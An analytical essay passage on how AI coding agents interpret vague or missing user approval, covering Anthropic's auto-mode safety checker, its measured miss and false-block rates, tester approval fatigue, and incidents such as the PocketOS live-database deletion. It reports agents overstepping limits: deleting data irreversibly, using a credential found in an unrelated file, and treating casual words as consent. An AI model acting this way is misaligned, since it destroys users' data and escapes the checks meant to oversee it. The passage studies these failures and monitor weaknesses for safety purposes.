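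The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes those so that the agent can't cause a bad decision by, for example, claiming that the user had implicitly approved. It also removes the agent's search results, since an attacker could plant instructions there. So if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the checker's input doesn't show whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up.

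Anthropic also tried giving the checker only the agent's commands. This version missed the fewest oversteps, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it could detect danger from the commands but couldn't see the users' requests.

The review has two stages. A quick filter flags anything doubtful, and the model then reasons at more length about whatever the filter has flagged. Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped:

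| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The value of the longer reasoning depends on how common oversteps are. If one action in a thousand is an overstep, then among 100,000 actions the longer reasoning prevents about 8,100 needless blocks and lets through about 10 more oversteps. It is then worthwhile unless a missed overstep is more than about 800 times as bad as a needless block. A needless block is usually minor, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. The software involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

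The 17% figure is rough, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they leave out oversteps that nobody noticed, which might be subtler and harder for the checker to catch. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the quick filter, which could make the filter's result look somewhat better than it would on new cases.

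In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague approval as covering a specific act. After one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the agent force-pushed, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic comments that one approval isn't a pattern. Similarly, the whip maker in *Hobbs* had accepted several batches of eelskins before its silence bound it.

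Anthropic says it has tried to correct this by rewording the checker's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. This is unsurprising, because a checker that required users to name every act exactly would also block the routine steps they take for granted, like those Lieber's housekeeper left unstated when she sent for soupmeat.

When one agent delegates work to another, the second receives the instruction as though a user had written it, so everything in it appears authorised. The checker therefore reviews the task at delegation, when it can still compare the task with what the user said.

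### What an approval is worth

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why, mostly by describing how badly it works to ask users to approve individual actions. Users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents.

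Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through single requests by reflex. The contrast is some evidence for that, but there are other explanations. Most single commands are harmless and deserve approval, while a user may reject a whole plan just to change one of its many choices. The figures show that people who see a plan often want something different. An agent that asks only about individual commands may never give them a convenient moment to say so.

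An experiment provides better evidence of inattention. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

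Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than auto mode alone. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

These results can go into the earlier formula for silence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a user would object to an action if they thought about it, that objectors refuse 13.6% of the time, and that everyone else always approves. After the user clicks "approve", the chance that they would object is still 27%. After fifty requests, it would be about 29%. The click is hardly better evidence of consent than silence was when only one objector in ten spoke up.

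Real users may be more attentive than the testers, who weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it vanished. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful or keener to finish. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show how either side would handle a doubtful case such as the server branches. A checker could score 100% on this test by blocking everything, so the 89% is impressive only if the rate of needless blocks is also low, and Anthropic measured that rate on different actions.

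Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

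Selection could distort this comparison. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. People also chose their mode at the time, and those doing risky work may have preferred manual approval, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems. Their sessions would then contain more harm even if manual approval were the safer mode.

The comparison also depends on how often sessions are flagged in each mode. If 10,000 sessions in each mode led to 100 flags under manual approval and 300 under auto mode, the reported percentages would mean about 6 harmful sessions under manual approval and 7 under auto mode. Auto mode would then have the lower percentage but slightly more harmful sessions. Anthropic could settle this by publishing harmful sessions as a share of all sessions.

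Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a block, and treats this as evidence that the checker is useful. But false alarms alone could account for the whole figure. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one needless block.

Anthropic measured nearly all of this itself and had a product to promote, though it did disclose that its checker missed 17% of oversteps. Even a large bias is unlikely to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The gap supports using a checker for people who approve by habit. It is weak evidence about people who read every request, for whom Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards.

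Many users also find the requests tiresome enough to stop them. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In von Wright's terms, they have given strong permission for every such command, including ones they have never considered. Auto mode nevertheless disregards permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code. This overrides users' explicit permission, on the reasonable guess that they wanted fewer interruptions and had no view about most of what they were permitting.

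Some users wanted neither option. Those who had never chosen a default received a notice in the product, and their new sessions then started in auto mode. If most of them stay in auto mode, that will be partly because people tend to keep defaults, so Anthropic can't count it as approval.

### The PocketOS database

Accounts of individual incidents contain details that these averages leave out, but they can't show how often agents misread silence, because hardly anyone writes about an agent that read it correctly.

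In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, published an account of how a coding agent had deleted the company's live database. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work on a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file.

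Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses, but the hosting company, Railway, also accepted it for deleting data. A single command took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it. Railway later recovered the data.

Two kinds of silence contributed to the incident. Nobody had told the agent to leave the live database alone, because that was too obvious to say. Crane's team also hadn't forbidden it to use the token for deletions, because they did not realise the token could delete anything. Anyone was very unlikely to have stated either limit in advance, so the absence of these limits was not evidence of permission.

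One written rule came close to covering the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted an instruction not to run destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, but the rule's purpose strongly supports applying the same restriction, since losing a database is much worse than losing some of a project's history. Reading the rule as a complete list, however, could suggest that other destructive commands were allowed.

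The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. A model's later explanation is poor evidence of why it acted. But if this one is accurate, checking the volume's contents would probably have prevented the loss, and the agent would not have needed to ask Crane.

Anthropic's rules for auto mode cover almost exactly this situation. In one blocked case from the company's incident log, an agent hits a login error and starts searching files for other credentials. Crane's agent ran in another company's product, where auto mode's checker did not apply.

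### Software that nobody had mentioned

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* reconstructs an incident in which the agent's written guidelines did not mention installing software. Whoever wrote the guidelines most likely had not thought of it, so the omission was not a sign that they approved.

But the supervising agent's order to stand down was still in force, so the agent did not have to interpret that gap on its own. It still took a casual "continué" as approval. In most of its misses, Anthropic's checker makes the same mistake of treating a general word of encouragement as consent to a particular act. Better guidelines on installing software might have helped, but an agent that takes "continué" as approval might do so even with better guidelines.

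The agent itself had also announced the missing approval. OpenAI's Spec gives a model's own messages no authority, so under that rule the announcement could not replace the person's permission. An agent's announcement can count only if the agent then stops and waits for an answer.

### The lost instruction

Summer Yue's silence had a different cause. She had foreseen the danger and typed an instruction telling OpenClaw to wait, which is all anyone could reasonably ask of a principal, but compaction removed it.

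Yue also noticed the deletions as they happened. In the posts that Willison reproduced, she says she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Her objection was clear and prompt, but for a while it had no effect. An agent that relies on people to object needs to give them a way to do so from wherever they are.

OpenAI's Spec acknowledges that ChatGPT also drops parts of very long conversations, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. Users can't solve this by writing more clearly. Software can store limits outside the conversation and add them again after each compaction. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, however, repeating the instruction reduced the deletions but did not end them.

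A restrictive default would have given Yue a second layer of protection. She had asked the agent only to suggest what to delete. If the summary lost her warning but kept that request, it would have contained no permission to delete anything, and an agent that needed permission would have stopped. If compaction had instead removed a permission she had given, the agent would have had to ask again, and she could have answered in a few seconds.
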